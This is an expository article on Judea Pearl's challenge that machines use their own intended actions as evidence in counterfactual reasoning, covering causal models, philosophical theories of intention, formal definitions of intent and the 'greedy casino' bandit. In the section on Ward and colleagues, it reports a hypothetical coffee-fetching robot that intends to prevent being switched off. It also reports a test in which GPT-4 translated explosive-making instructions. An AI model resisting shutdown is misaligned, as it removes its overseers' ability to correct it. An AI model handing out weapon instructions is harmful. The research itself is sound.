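# Machine counterfactual reasoning and the use of one's own intentions as evidence

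## Pearl's challenge and the causal terms it needs

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if some variable had taken a different value, given what did happen. An everyday example is "Had I left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train." People mostly reason this way after the fact, to learn from a mistake, but they can also do it in advance. Someone may notice what he is about to do, wonder why, and consider how things would go if he did something else. Researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory and the philosophy of action have asked what this ability consists of and whether a machine could have it.

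The computer scientist Judea Pearl posed the best-known version of this challenge. He won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities, and has studied reasoning about cause and effect since the late 1980s. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, he describes a former smoker who is tempted to light a cigarette. Pearl argues that the man should think hard about the reasons behind that intention and ask whether acting against it might lead to a better outcome. He calls conceiving of one's own intent and then using it as evidence in causal reasoning "a level of self-awareness (if not consciousness)" that no machine he knew of had reached. He adds that he would like to "lead a machine into temptation and have it say, 'No.'"

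Pearl gives the idea only a few lines and proposes no test for it. Taken apart, it comes to four abilities:

1. The machine represents its intention. Some state inside it stands for the intended action, meaning the action it will take if it deliberates no further. This may differ from the realised action, the one it finally takes.
2. It knows the intention before it acts, and early enough to do something else.
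3. It draws inferences from the intention. That it is about to do this particular thing is evidence about the circumstances that led it there, and so about how the alternatives would turn out.
4. It lets the result of those inferences change what it does.

A system can have some of these without the others. A simple controller may hold its next command in memory for a few milliseconds, and so represent an intended action, without any other part of the machine using that information. A footballer may explain after the match why he passed to one teammate and not another, but Pearl doubts that such reasons often trigger the pass. The player reconstructs them afterwards, too late to help him make it. A smoker may correctly infer that his urge comes from a bad day at work and that the cigarette will make things worse, and light it anyway. A program with a fixed rule against cigarettes will refuse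 every one without any inference. So a refusal alone does not meet the challenge, even though Pearl says he wants to hear one. The machine must have been on course to act, registered that it was, and stopped because of what it concluded.

Pearl explains why an intention can serve as evidence most clearly in his example of a football coach who tells a player, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie." The coach wants the player to choose differently in similar situations, but he could never list those situations and hardly knows them himself. He points to the player's action instead, because it represents what the player intended at the moment of decision. That intention resulted from everything the player saw, wanted and half-noticed, most of which has no name, so the player can use the intention as a label for all of it. An agent that notices its own intention before acting can use it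 the same way, while it can still change what it does.

### Structural causal models and confounding

Computing any of this requires a causal model. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives its variable's value as a function of that variable's direct causes and of background factors. The background factors, called exogenous variables, are those whose causes the modeller leaves unexplained. The equations are deterministic, and probabilities arise because nobody knows the exact values of the background factors.

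Unlike the equations of school algebra, these equations have a direction. Pearl (2021) shows this with a spring in *Turing Award Lecture*, the text of a talk he gave in 2012. Let X be the weight on the spring and Y its length, with Y = 2X and X = 1. The solution is X = 1, Y = 2. The pair X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 has the same solution, so the two pairs are algebraically equivalent. Suppose someone then hangs a weight of 3 on the spring. In the first pair, replacing X = 1 with X = 3 gives Y = 6, which is right. In the second, replacing X = Y/2 with X = 3 gives Y = 4, which is wrong. Only the first pair describes how the weight determines the length. Pearl compares the equality sign in such a model to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse.

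An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes do(x) for the intervention that sets X to the value x from outside, cutting X off from its usual causes. He traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1943 modelled a government fixing a price by changing the equation for that price. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold later simplified this by deleting the equation.

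The cut matters because whatever normally causes an action may also affect the outcome. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a shop manager who wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. She could look up sales from earlier periods when toothpaste cost that much. But perhaps it cost that much because supplies were short, in which case every other shop had raised its price too and customers had nowhere cheaper to go. If she now raises the price on her own initiative, customers can buy elsewhere, so the old figures will mislead her.

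A confounder is a factor that influences both an action and its outcome. Age is one example, since young people may be more likely to see an advertisement for surfboards and also more likely to buy a surfboard whether they see it or not. An analyst who knows everyone's age can remove the distortion by comparing people of the same age. This is not possible with an unobserved confounder, which is one that nobody has measured. The former smoker may well have an unobserved confounder. If stress both brings on his urge and makes one cigarette more likely to end in a full relapse, then it confounds the relation between smoking and relapse, and it is unobserved until he notices that he is under stress.

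### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the Ladder of Causation. The shop example has a question for each level. Let X be the price of toothpaste and p its current value. Let T equal 1 if a customer buys toothpaste, and F equal 1 if the customer buys floss.

- Seeing: how likely is a customer who bought toothpaste to buy floss as well? The formula is P(F = 1 | T = 1), an ordinary conditional probability. The shop can count the answer off its records.
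- Doing: how likely will customers be to buy floss if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste? Here the formula is P(F = 1 | do(X = 2p)). An experiment would settle it, and so, sometimes, would a good causal model together with the records.
- Imagining: how likely is it that a customer who bought toothpaste at the present price would still have bought it at double the price? The formula is P(T_{X=2p} = 1 | X = p, T = 1), where T_{X=2p} stands for the value T would have had if X had been 2p.

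The last formula gives the price two different values. The terms to the right of the bar describe what happened, and those to the left describe a world that conflicts with it. No experiment can produce both for the same customer on the same occasion.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, name this arrangement the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and treat it formally. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, write that each level needs more detailed information than the one below. More of the lower-level information does not make up the difference. The shop could not learn what a price rise would do from passive observations alone, even if it had infinitely many.

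The step from doing to imagining is harder to see. Pearl gives an example in a 2024 interview, Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a drug makes no difference to the death rate. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may kill one patient in ten and save another one in ten. Even a perfect experiment would produce the same figures in both cases, so it can't show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. He would have died anyway if the drug does nothing, but he might have lived if it kills some patients and saves others.

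In 2018 Pearl used the ladder to argue that the machines of the time were far from meeting his challenge. He said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that deep learning worked entirely on the level of seeing and that its achievements amounted to fitting curves to data. If he was right, such a machine could not reason from its intentions, however accurate its information about them, because it could not reason about alternatives.

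Pearl has since qualified the argument. In the Causal Bandits Podcast interview, he said that language models train on text written by people who had causal models of the world, and that a program can copy those models. The ladder limits what a learner can get from raw observations, so it does not limit such a program in the same way. He called the mixture of so many borrowed models a salad and could not say what results from it. His preferred test is a story in which a court orders an execution, a captain passes on the order, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. He would not, because the second rifleman's shot would have killed him. The language model Pearl tried first replied that shooting people is illegal in California, then requested that he restate assumptions it could have derived from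 the story, and answered correctly after enough prompting. This anecdote about one unnamed system from 2024 is weak evidence about present ones.

Some philosophers still rely on the stricter position. The 2026 paper *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* draws on Pearl for the premise that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Pearl's later remarks weaken that support considerably, but they don't settle whether copying a causal model amounts to understanding it. In any case, the questions about the riflemen concern other people's actions, so a program might answer them all correctly without knowing what it was itself about to do.

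### A counterfactual in three steps

Given a structural causal model, computing a counterfactual is almost mechanical. Pearl's lecture has an example about a garden sprinkler, a pavement and the weather, which still works when cut down to two variables. Let X = 1 if the sprinkler is on, and Y = 1 if the pavement is wet. There is one background factor, the season: U = 1 when it is dry and U = 0 when it is rainy, each for half the year. A timer runs the sprinkler in the dry season only, and in the rainy season it rains every day. The equations are:

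X = U

Y = 1 if X = 1 or U = 0, and otherwise Y = 0

One day the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet. Would the pavement have been wet if the sprinkler had been off?

The first step is to infer the background factors from what happened. The sprinkler is on, and by the first equation it runs only when U = 1, so this is the dry season. The second step is to change the action by replacing X = U with X = 0. U keeps its inferred value, because switching off a sprinkler does not change the season. The third step is to compute the new outcome from the resulting equations. The pavement is wet only if X = 1 or U = 0, and neither holds, so Y = 0 and the pavement would have been dry.

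For the same two variables, the probability of a wet pavement with the sprinkler off is different at each of the three levels. On days when an observer sees the sprinkler off, the season is rainy and the pavement is always wet, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 1. If someone disconnects the sprinkler for a whole year, the pavement is wet on half the days, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 1/2. Given that the sprinkler is on, the probability that the pavement would have been wet without it, P(Y_{X=0} = 1 | X = 1), is 0.

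The three answers differ because the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, which makes it a confounder. If a coin toss, rather than the timer, controlled the sprinkler, the sprinkler's state would carry no information about the season, and all three answers would be 1/2.

Real cases are seldom so clean, and the first step then yields probabilities instead of a definite value. Suppose the timer goes wrong on one day in ten, whatever the season. A running sprinkler now makes the dry season 90 per cent likely, and the three answers become 0.9 for seeing, 0.5 for doing and 0.1 for imagining. In general, one works out how probable each setting u of the background factors is, given the evidence, computes the outcome under the changed action for each setting, and adds up:

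P(Y_{X=x'} = y | evidence) = the sum, over all u, of P(u | evidence) × [1 if the changed model gives Y = y at u, otherwise 0]

### Why the smoker's question is a counterfactual

That calculation didn't use the wet pavement, because knowing that the sprinkler was on was enough to reveal the season. The former smoker is in a similar position. He has not smoked yet, so he has no outcome to look at, but he knows what he is inclined to do.

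Pearl writes the required quantity as P(Y_{X=x'} = y' | X = x). The machine, or the smoker, treats the intended action as an observed event, X = x, and then considers what would follow from doing x' instead. Let X = 1 if the smoker lights the cigarette and X = 0 if he doesn't, and let Y = 1 if he is still a non-smoker in a month. He wants to compare what Y would be under each act, given that he now intends X = 1.

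He is asking about this evening, with this urge and whatever lies behind it. He cannot get the answer from observed frequencies, because P(Y = 1 | X = 0) describes occasions on which people like him did not smoke, and on most of those occasions they probably felt no urge. Their circumstances were different from his, much as the days with the sprinkler off were different days. An experiment does not quite give him the answer either. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is the result of keeping people from smoking whatever their inclination, averaged over bad evenings and good ones. The do-operator cuts the act off from its causes, which removes whatever he could have inferred from the urge.

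As long as X is the only variable for what he does, the whole question can't be expressed at the level of doing, because do(X = 0) sets X to 0 and adding the condition X = 1 produces a contradiction. Expressing it requires two versions of the evening that share the same background factors, an actual one in which he is about to light up and an imagined one in which he leaves the cigarette alone. A question is counterfactual in Pearl's sense if it keeps the evidence from one course of events while supposing another, so this one belongs on the third level even though nothing in it concerns the past.

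Statisticians have long studied the same quantity as part of the effect of treatment on the treated. People who choose a treatment often differ from people who do not, so one can ask how the first group would have fared without it, rather than how the whole population would. Pearl regards this as one of the simpler counterfactuals, and there are many results on how to estimate it from data. The counterfactual decision criterion, a rule for choosing actions, builds on it.

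All of this still requires assumptions. Nobody observes the true structural model, as Bareinboim (2025) stresses, and causal diagrams encode what an analyst is prepared to assume about it. The assumptions that matter for the smoker are about himself, specifically how urges like this one arise and what else their causes affect. So Pearl wants his machine to have a causal model of its own software as well as of the world.

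The formula is also loose because Pearl uses X for both the intended action and the realised one. The sprinkler really was on, but the smoker has not yet smoked the cigarette. If his reasoning goes well, he won't, and the event X = 1, on which he conditioned, will never take place. Using one variable is harmless while intention and action agree, but the reasoning is meant to allow them to differ, so the intention needs its own variable.

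## What an intention is and how it can enter a causal model

Giving an intention its own variable requires deciding what the variable stands for, and the word "intention" covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of bringing about another, and doing something intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that computer scientists have not agreed on a formal definition either. Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who wrote a well-known book on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to find one the road to hell.

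A causal model must distinguish an intention from a desire, a plan and a prediction, because each has different causes and effects. It does not need a complete theory of intention.

### Desire, plan and prediction

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of how intentions differ from desires. Someone can want to see a film tonight and also want to stay in and work. Once she intends to see the film, she has settled the question. She does not reconsider without a new reason, she works out how to get to the cinema, and she turns down a friend who suggests dinner at the same hour. Even her strongest desire need not have these effects, because a desire involves no commitment to act.

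Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a formal logic on Bratman's ideas in 1990 and defined intention as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists some of the roles an intention plays on this view. Agents use their existing intentions to rule out conflicting new ones, track whether their attempts are succeeding, and need not intend every side effect they expect.

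Bratman thinks of intentions as plans, which are usually partial and which the agent fills in as the time approaches. But a plan in the everyday sense, a worked-out series of steps, is not yet an intention, since an office may have a detailed evacuation plan that nobody is carrying out. An intention may also exist without a plan, as when someone waves to a friend on the spur of the moment. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. The paper applies it to programs that have no model of the world and learn by trial and error which acts bring reward, though it concedes that what they have learned may not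 count as beliefs.

Bratman's account does not fit Pearl's smoker very well. The man gave up cigarettes some time ago, so his settled intention, in Bratman's sense, is not to smoke. As he reaches for the lighter, he notices an inclination that conflicts with that intention. Pearl calls this inclination the man's intent and wants him to reconsider it, whereas a Bratman intention resists reconsideration. Bratman rightly values that resistance, because it lets people coordinate with others and with their own later selves, and decide in advance for moments when they will think badly, such as when they are tempted. An agent that reopened every decision whenever it noticed what it was about to do would lose these benefits. The variable Pearl needs therefore stands for whatever the agent is on course to do, whether or not it has settled on doing it.

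An intention differs from a prediction of one's own behaviour. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that when a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. A program that forecasts its own next output may be in the detective's position, because its forecast could be perfectly accurate and still play no part in producing the output.

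Anscombe also held that people know their intentional actions without observing them or inferring them from evidence. In her book *Intention* (1957), she introduces this idea with people's knowledge of some of their own movements. Someone asked why he is ringing a bell can refuse the question by saying he didn't know he was ringing it, in which case he wasn't ringing it intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, people have this kind of knowledge of the purpose of their movements as well as the movements themselves.

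Paul Grice objected that if deciding to do something meant believing without evidence that one will do it, every decision would be "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that people know what they want to do and infer that they will do it from what they know of their abilities. Some cases are also hard to square with Anscombe's view. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. If he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally, yet he may not know as he writes that he is making ten. And a forgetful man may intend to post some bills on his way to work without believing that he will.

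Pearl's challenge requires the agent to know its intention before it acts. The agent could know this on either Anscombe's account or Grice's, so the challenge does not depend on which of them is right. But the example of the man with the bills shows that knowing what one intends is different from knowing what one will do, which is another reason to use two variables.

### Intended action and intended outcome

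A second ambiguity causes more trouble in the formal literature. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguishes whether an agent intended to perform an action from whether the agent intended a particular outcome in performing it.

Formal work on decisions that follows Pearl models an intention as an action. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) considers a driver, Rob, who operates a turn signal and a steering wheel; his destination is not part of the model. If nothing interferes, his background circumstances u determine what he does through the equation a = f(u). Seeing him do a therefore proves that u is one of the circumstances that lead to a.

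An agent can know its intended action without knowing its intended outcome. A woman walks into the kitchen, opens a drawer and cannot remember what she came for. She knows that she is about to search the drawer, and she can infer that she came for a reason. In the reverse case, a man is driving to the dentist along the road he usually takes to work. He knows where he wants to go, but he hasn't noticed that he is about to turn towards the office out of habit. That turn is his intended action in the technical sense, because he will make it if he deliberates no further, although in ordinary English he doesn't intend it.

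Knowing an intended action supports different reasoning from knowing an intended outcome. The smoker's intention to smoke is evidence of his stress, but if he also knows what outcome he intends, he can look for a better way to achieve it. For example, if he wants the cigarette as an excuse to leave a dull party, he could just go outside.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended action does not suit Pearl's purpose. It requires that the agent performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. By this definition, a smoker who stops himself before lighting up did not intend to smoke, and neither did one who lights up expecting to be worse off for it. The definition is meant for judging what someone has done, and it does not cover actions that the agent considers and abandons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of intended outcomes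 is more useful here.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would have chosen differently had his act made no difference to that outcome. The exact definition requires the probabilities the agent assigns to different causal models and background conditions, a utility for each way things could turn out, and a set of alternative actions to compare with the one he chose.

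Suppose the agent does a. Take some set O of outcome variables and imagine that he does an alternative a' instead, while the variables in O still take the values that a would have given them. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if two conditions hold:

1. For at least one alternative a', the expected utility of a' with O fixed in this way is at least as high as the expected utility of a.
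2. No smaller set of variables taken from O meets condition 1.

In other words, O contains exactly the variables the agent was trying to influence, and once they have the values he wants, he no longer has a motive for doing a. The outcome he intends is the value of O with the highest expected utility among those he considers possible if he does a.

In their main example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he himself goes to jail, and he does not care about Sibella. If the bomb is sure to kill both of them and carries a one in ten chance of jail, planting it is worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80 to him. If he instead gained 50 from each death, planting it would still be worth 80. The table gives the value of not planting it when one or both deaths would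 happen anyway.

| Deaths that would happen without the bomb | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

When Louis wants only Rufus dead, guaranteeing that one death raises the value of not planting the bomb to 100, which is more than 80, so he intends to kill Rufus. Guaranteeing only Sibella's death does not change that value. Guaranteeing both deaths also raises it to 100, but condition 2 excludes that set because it is larger than necessary. Louis therefore foresees Sibella's death but does not intend it.

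When Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, guaranteeing either death alone is worth only 50 to him, and he would still plant the bomb. He would lose his motive only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both. The rough idea wrongly implies that he intends neither, because it tests each death separately. If the bomb made no difference to Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The definition therefore uses sets of variables.

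Criminal law often treats a case like Sibella's more severely. If someone blows up an aeroplane to collect its insurance, the passengers' deaths are a side effect, but few courts would call them unintended. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) therefore includes oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent foresees but does not want, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. The broader concept is useful for assigning blame, but an agent trying to find out what it is acting for needs the narrower one, which excludes such side effects.

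Under this definition, a person can also intend an outcome that never happens. Suppose a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, and recovery was the better of the two results he considered possible, so he intended recovery. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the word "intend" fits badly when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but it would be odd to say that he intends to.

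Means are harder to handle because whether an outcome counts as an intended means can depend on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. Suppose the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping, and the impact causes both the death and the stop. Then the bystander intends the impact, because it is his means of saving the five, but he does not intend the death. If the modeller leaves out the impact and has the death itself stop the trolley, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence on the model, and suggest that the simpler model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025)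 gives some support to keeping the variables separate, because it argues that a person can intend one thing without intending another that he knows to be equivalent to it.

The definition can also give the wrong answer when one goal is a means to another. Suppose studying is worth −1 to a student in itself, good grades are worth 10, and the job that good grades bring is worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If she were sure of the job but not the grades, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. If she were sure of the grades, she would also get the job, and not studying would be worth 20, so she would not study. The definition therefore implies that she intends to get the grades but not the job, which is plainly wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her, but a modeller would have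 to notice the problem first.

What someone intends can also depend on what else he might have done, so the question may have no single answer until the alternatives are known. For example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way.

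### What Ward and colleagues add

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this definition and corrects two faults in it. Its example is a program that recommends videos and earns a reward whenever the user watches. The user watches anything that matches his taste and anything addictive. The program earns its highest reward when he falls asleep with the app running, but none of its recommendations can make that happen. The last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks the best result the agent considers possible. By that rule, the program intends the user to leave the app running in his sleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend him to watch while awake, even though that is why it chose the video.

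Ward and colleagues avoid this by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular circumstances. They look for the smallest set of outcomes, guaranteed in the smallest set of circumstances, that would make some alternative at least as good for the agent. When the user is asleep, the choice of video makes no difference, so those circumstances are excluded. When he is awake, the choice does matter, and the program intentionally causes him to watch. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model.

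Their definition handles side effects much as the earlier one does. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Their example of intended means is a robot that fetches coffee. The robot intends to acquire the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to prevent anyone from switching the robot off, because it would skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed.

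Failed actions are harder to fit into Ward and colleagues' definition of intent. If a robotic surgeon operates and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. If the patient survives because of the operation, the surgeon intentionally caused the survival. Ward and colleagues say that intent in their sense does not depend on success, because it is relative to what the agent believes, but their formal definition is about outcomes that occur in given circumstances. When the patient dies, it yields no intended survival. To find out what the surgeon was trying to do, one has to look at the other circumstances it thought possible in which the operation works. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition states the failed intention more directly.

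Ward and colleagues also offer a test that does not require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to run to the right. This behaviour was consistent with an intention to get the coin and with an intention to reach the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

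Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. The results were less clear for a request to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between helping and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than whether the user would know how to make the explosive. It is hard to write a prompt that guarantees one outcome and changes nothing else,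 so a handful of such exchanges is weak evidence about what a language model intends.

An agent could ask itself the same question. The smoker can ask whether he would still light up if he were already calm, or if he had already left the party. He would infer the answer from what he expects he would do, so it would not be the direct knowledge of purpose that Anscombe had in mind. It could also be wrong if he misjudges how he would behave.

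### Are intentions causes?

Both definitions derive the intended outcome from the agent's beliefs, utilities and alternatives, and neither adds a variable for the intention itself to the model. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, argues that adding one would be a mistake because intentions are not causes. He thinks they need a separate layer on top of the causal model.

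Compagno's argument uses a model of exercise. Playing a sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. It also wins some of them medals. All these effects come from the same activity, so even a complete and correct causal model will not show which of them the athletes intend. To find out, a researcher has to interfere with an effect and see whether the action changes. She might, for example, ban some athletes from competitions. If they then train less, medals were among their reasons. But winning medals does not cause the training, because the training comes first. Pearl describes a variable as listening to its causes, and Compagno adapts the metaphor by saying that an action listens to some of its effects. He marks one variable in the diagram as the action and others as intended, but he adds no arrows, because an arrow from medals to training would mean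 that a later event caused an earlier one.

The reply is that the ban affects training through what the athletes believe. If the organisers secretly decide to award no medals this year, the athletes will train as hard as ever. If the organisers instead announce a ban but do not mean it, athletes who care about medals will train less, even though they could still win them. Training depends on the expectation of a medal together with the desire for one. Both precede the training, and a researcher can alter either. Compagno himself writes that someone turns on a stove to boil water only if she believes that it will work. When the model includes that belief, the cause comes before the effect.

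Ordinary usage also favours the reply. Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, propose that people think an agent did something intentionally to the extent that it causally depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen. If they are right, the everyday concept is already causal. But their claim is about how people judge, and people could be mistaken about what intentions are.

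Anscombe would have resisted the reply. She called an agent's practical knowledge the cause of his action only in the sense that it makes the action the kind of action it is, and she denied that it produces the action. Her followers point out that a state can cause the very behaviour it represents without the behaviour being intentional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes unintentionally. Such cases are a serious problem for causal definitions of intentional action. But Pearl's proposal requires only a state that comes before the act, normally leads to it, and can change without the agent's circumstances changing, and the nervous man has such a state too.

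Compagno is still right that a causal model of the outside world does not reveal what an agent is aiming at. That requires facts about the agent, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add as probabilities and utilities, and Compagno adds by experiment. But these facts describe states of the agent, so they can go into a larger causal model.

### The intention as a variable

For the smoker, let U stand for his background circumstances, including stress. Let I be his intended action, X his realised action, and Y whether he is still a non-smoker in a month. The equations have this form:

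I = f(U)

X = I if he deliberates no further, and otherwise whatever he decides after considering I

Y = g(X, U)

His desire for calm and his belief that a cigarette would bring it can each have a variable in the model, as causes of his intention, I. The calm itself, if it comes, is an effect of his action, X. The model therefore includes the calm both as something he has in mind before he acts and as an event afterwards, so no arrow has to point backwards in time.

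We can intervene on I as well as on X. Suppose a nicotine patch removes the smoker's urge without changing his stress. This is the intervention do(I = 0), and the lack of an urge is then no evidence of how stressed he is. A friend who takes the cigarette out of his hand intervenes on X instead, and leaves the urge as strong as before. Researchers have carried out the first kind of intervention on machines by altering words that a language model was planning to write.

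Giving intention its own variable, I, also removes the contradiction that arose when X stood for both intention and action. The smoker can now ask for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), I = 1), the probability that he will still be a non-smoker in a month if he leaves the cigarette alone, given that he was about to light it. Setting X to 0 does not change his intention, because the intention came first. His question is now at the level of doing rather than imagining, so experiments could in principle answer it.

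Intentions are harder to use as evidence when an agent takes several actions in sequence. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* illustrates this with a driver named Rob. His inclination to signal is evidence about his circumstances. If he overrides it and leaves the signal off, he changes the situation in which his next inclination, about the wheel, arises. He can then no longer take the two inclinations together as evidence of the circumstances that would have led him to both actions if he had not intervened.

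## How an intended action can serve as evidence

An agent can use its inclination to tell which option is better, even without knowing what caused the inclination. The usual demonstration is an imaginary casino in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015) by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl.

This "greedy casino" has two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. Its managers have noticed that they can predict which one a gambler will play from whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. A sober gambler plays M1 when the lights are steady and M2 when they are blinking. A drunk gambler does the opposite. The gamblers don't know they behave this way. Half of them are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the two factors are independent, so each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time.

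The law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. The managers install sensors that detect drunkenness and let the machines adjust their odds.

| Situation | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights steady | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
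| Drunk, lights blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A gambler's chances depend on how he uses his inclination:

- If he follows it, he wins 15 per cent of the time. Those who play M1 are in the first or last row, and (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Those who play M2 are in the middle rows, which also give (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15.
- If a coin toss sends him to a machine, he wins 30 per cent of the time. For M1 the average over all four rows is (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and for M2 it is the same.
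- If he goes against it, he wins 45 per cent of the time. A gambler who was about to play M1 and switches to M2 gets (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45, and so does one who switches from M2 to M1.

So he can triple his winnings by always playing the other machine, without knowing why this works. Even a gambler who knew the whole table, and could tell whether he was drunk and whether the lights were blinking, would do no better. He would pick the better machine in each row and win (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45.

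The inclination is also more useful here than either factor behind it. A gambler who knew the odds but noticed only that he was drunk could not tell which machine was better, since both pay drunk players 30 per cent on average. If he noticed only the lights, he could get 35 per cent by playing M2 when they are steady and M1 when they are blinking. His inclination tells him which combinations of the two factors are possible, and that is enough to identify the better machine, even though it does not tell him whether he is drunk or whether the lights are blinking.

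### Why neither observation nor experiment is enough

Suppose some suspicious customers stand in the casino and count wins. They find that ordinary players win 15 per cent of the time on both M1 and M2. They learn that the casino pays badly, but not which machine to play.

The state then sends inspectors, who distrust the customers' figures because the customers chose their own machines. The inspectors recruit players at random, pay them to play a machine chosen by a coin toss, and find that both machines pay out exactly 30 per cent of the time. The casino passes the test, although its real customers win half as often as the law intends. The inspectors haven't learned which machine is better either, and a larger trial would only confirm the tie.

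Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, whose payout rates it does not know and must learn from its wins and losses. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested several standard bandit algorithms in the casino. None did better than choosing at random, however long it ran. These algorithms look for the arm with the highest average reward under intervention, E[Y | do(x)], which is 0.30 for both arms in the casino.

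Confounding explains the difference between 15 and 30 per cent. Half the players whom the inspectors sent to M1 already intended to play it, and those players win 15 per cent of the time. For the whole group to win 30 per cent of the time, the other half, who had intended to play M2, must win 45 per cent of the time.

### The counterfactual decision criterion

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl turn this reasoning into a rule for choosing actions. They called it the regret decision criterion, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call it the counterfactual decision criterion. Given the intended action x', the agent should choose the action x that maximises

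E[Y_x | X = x']

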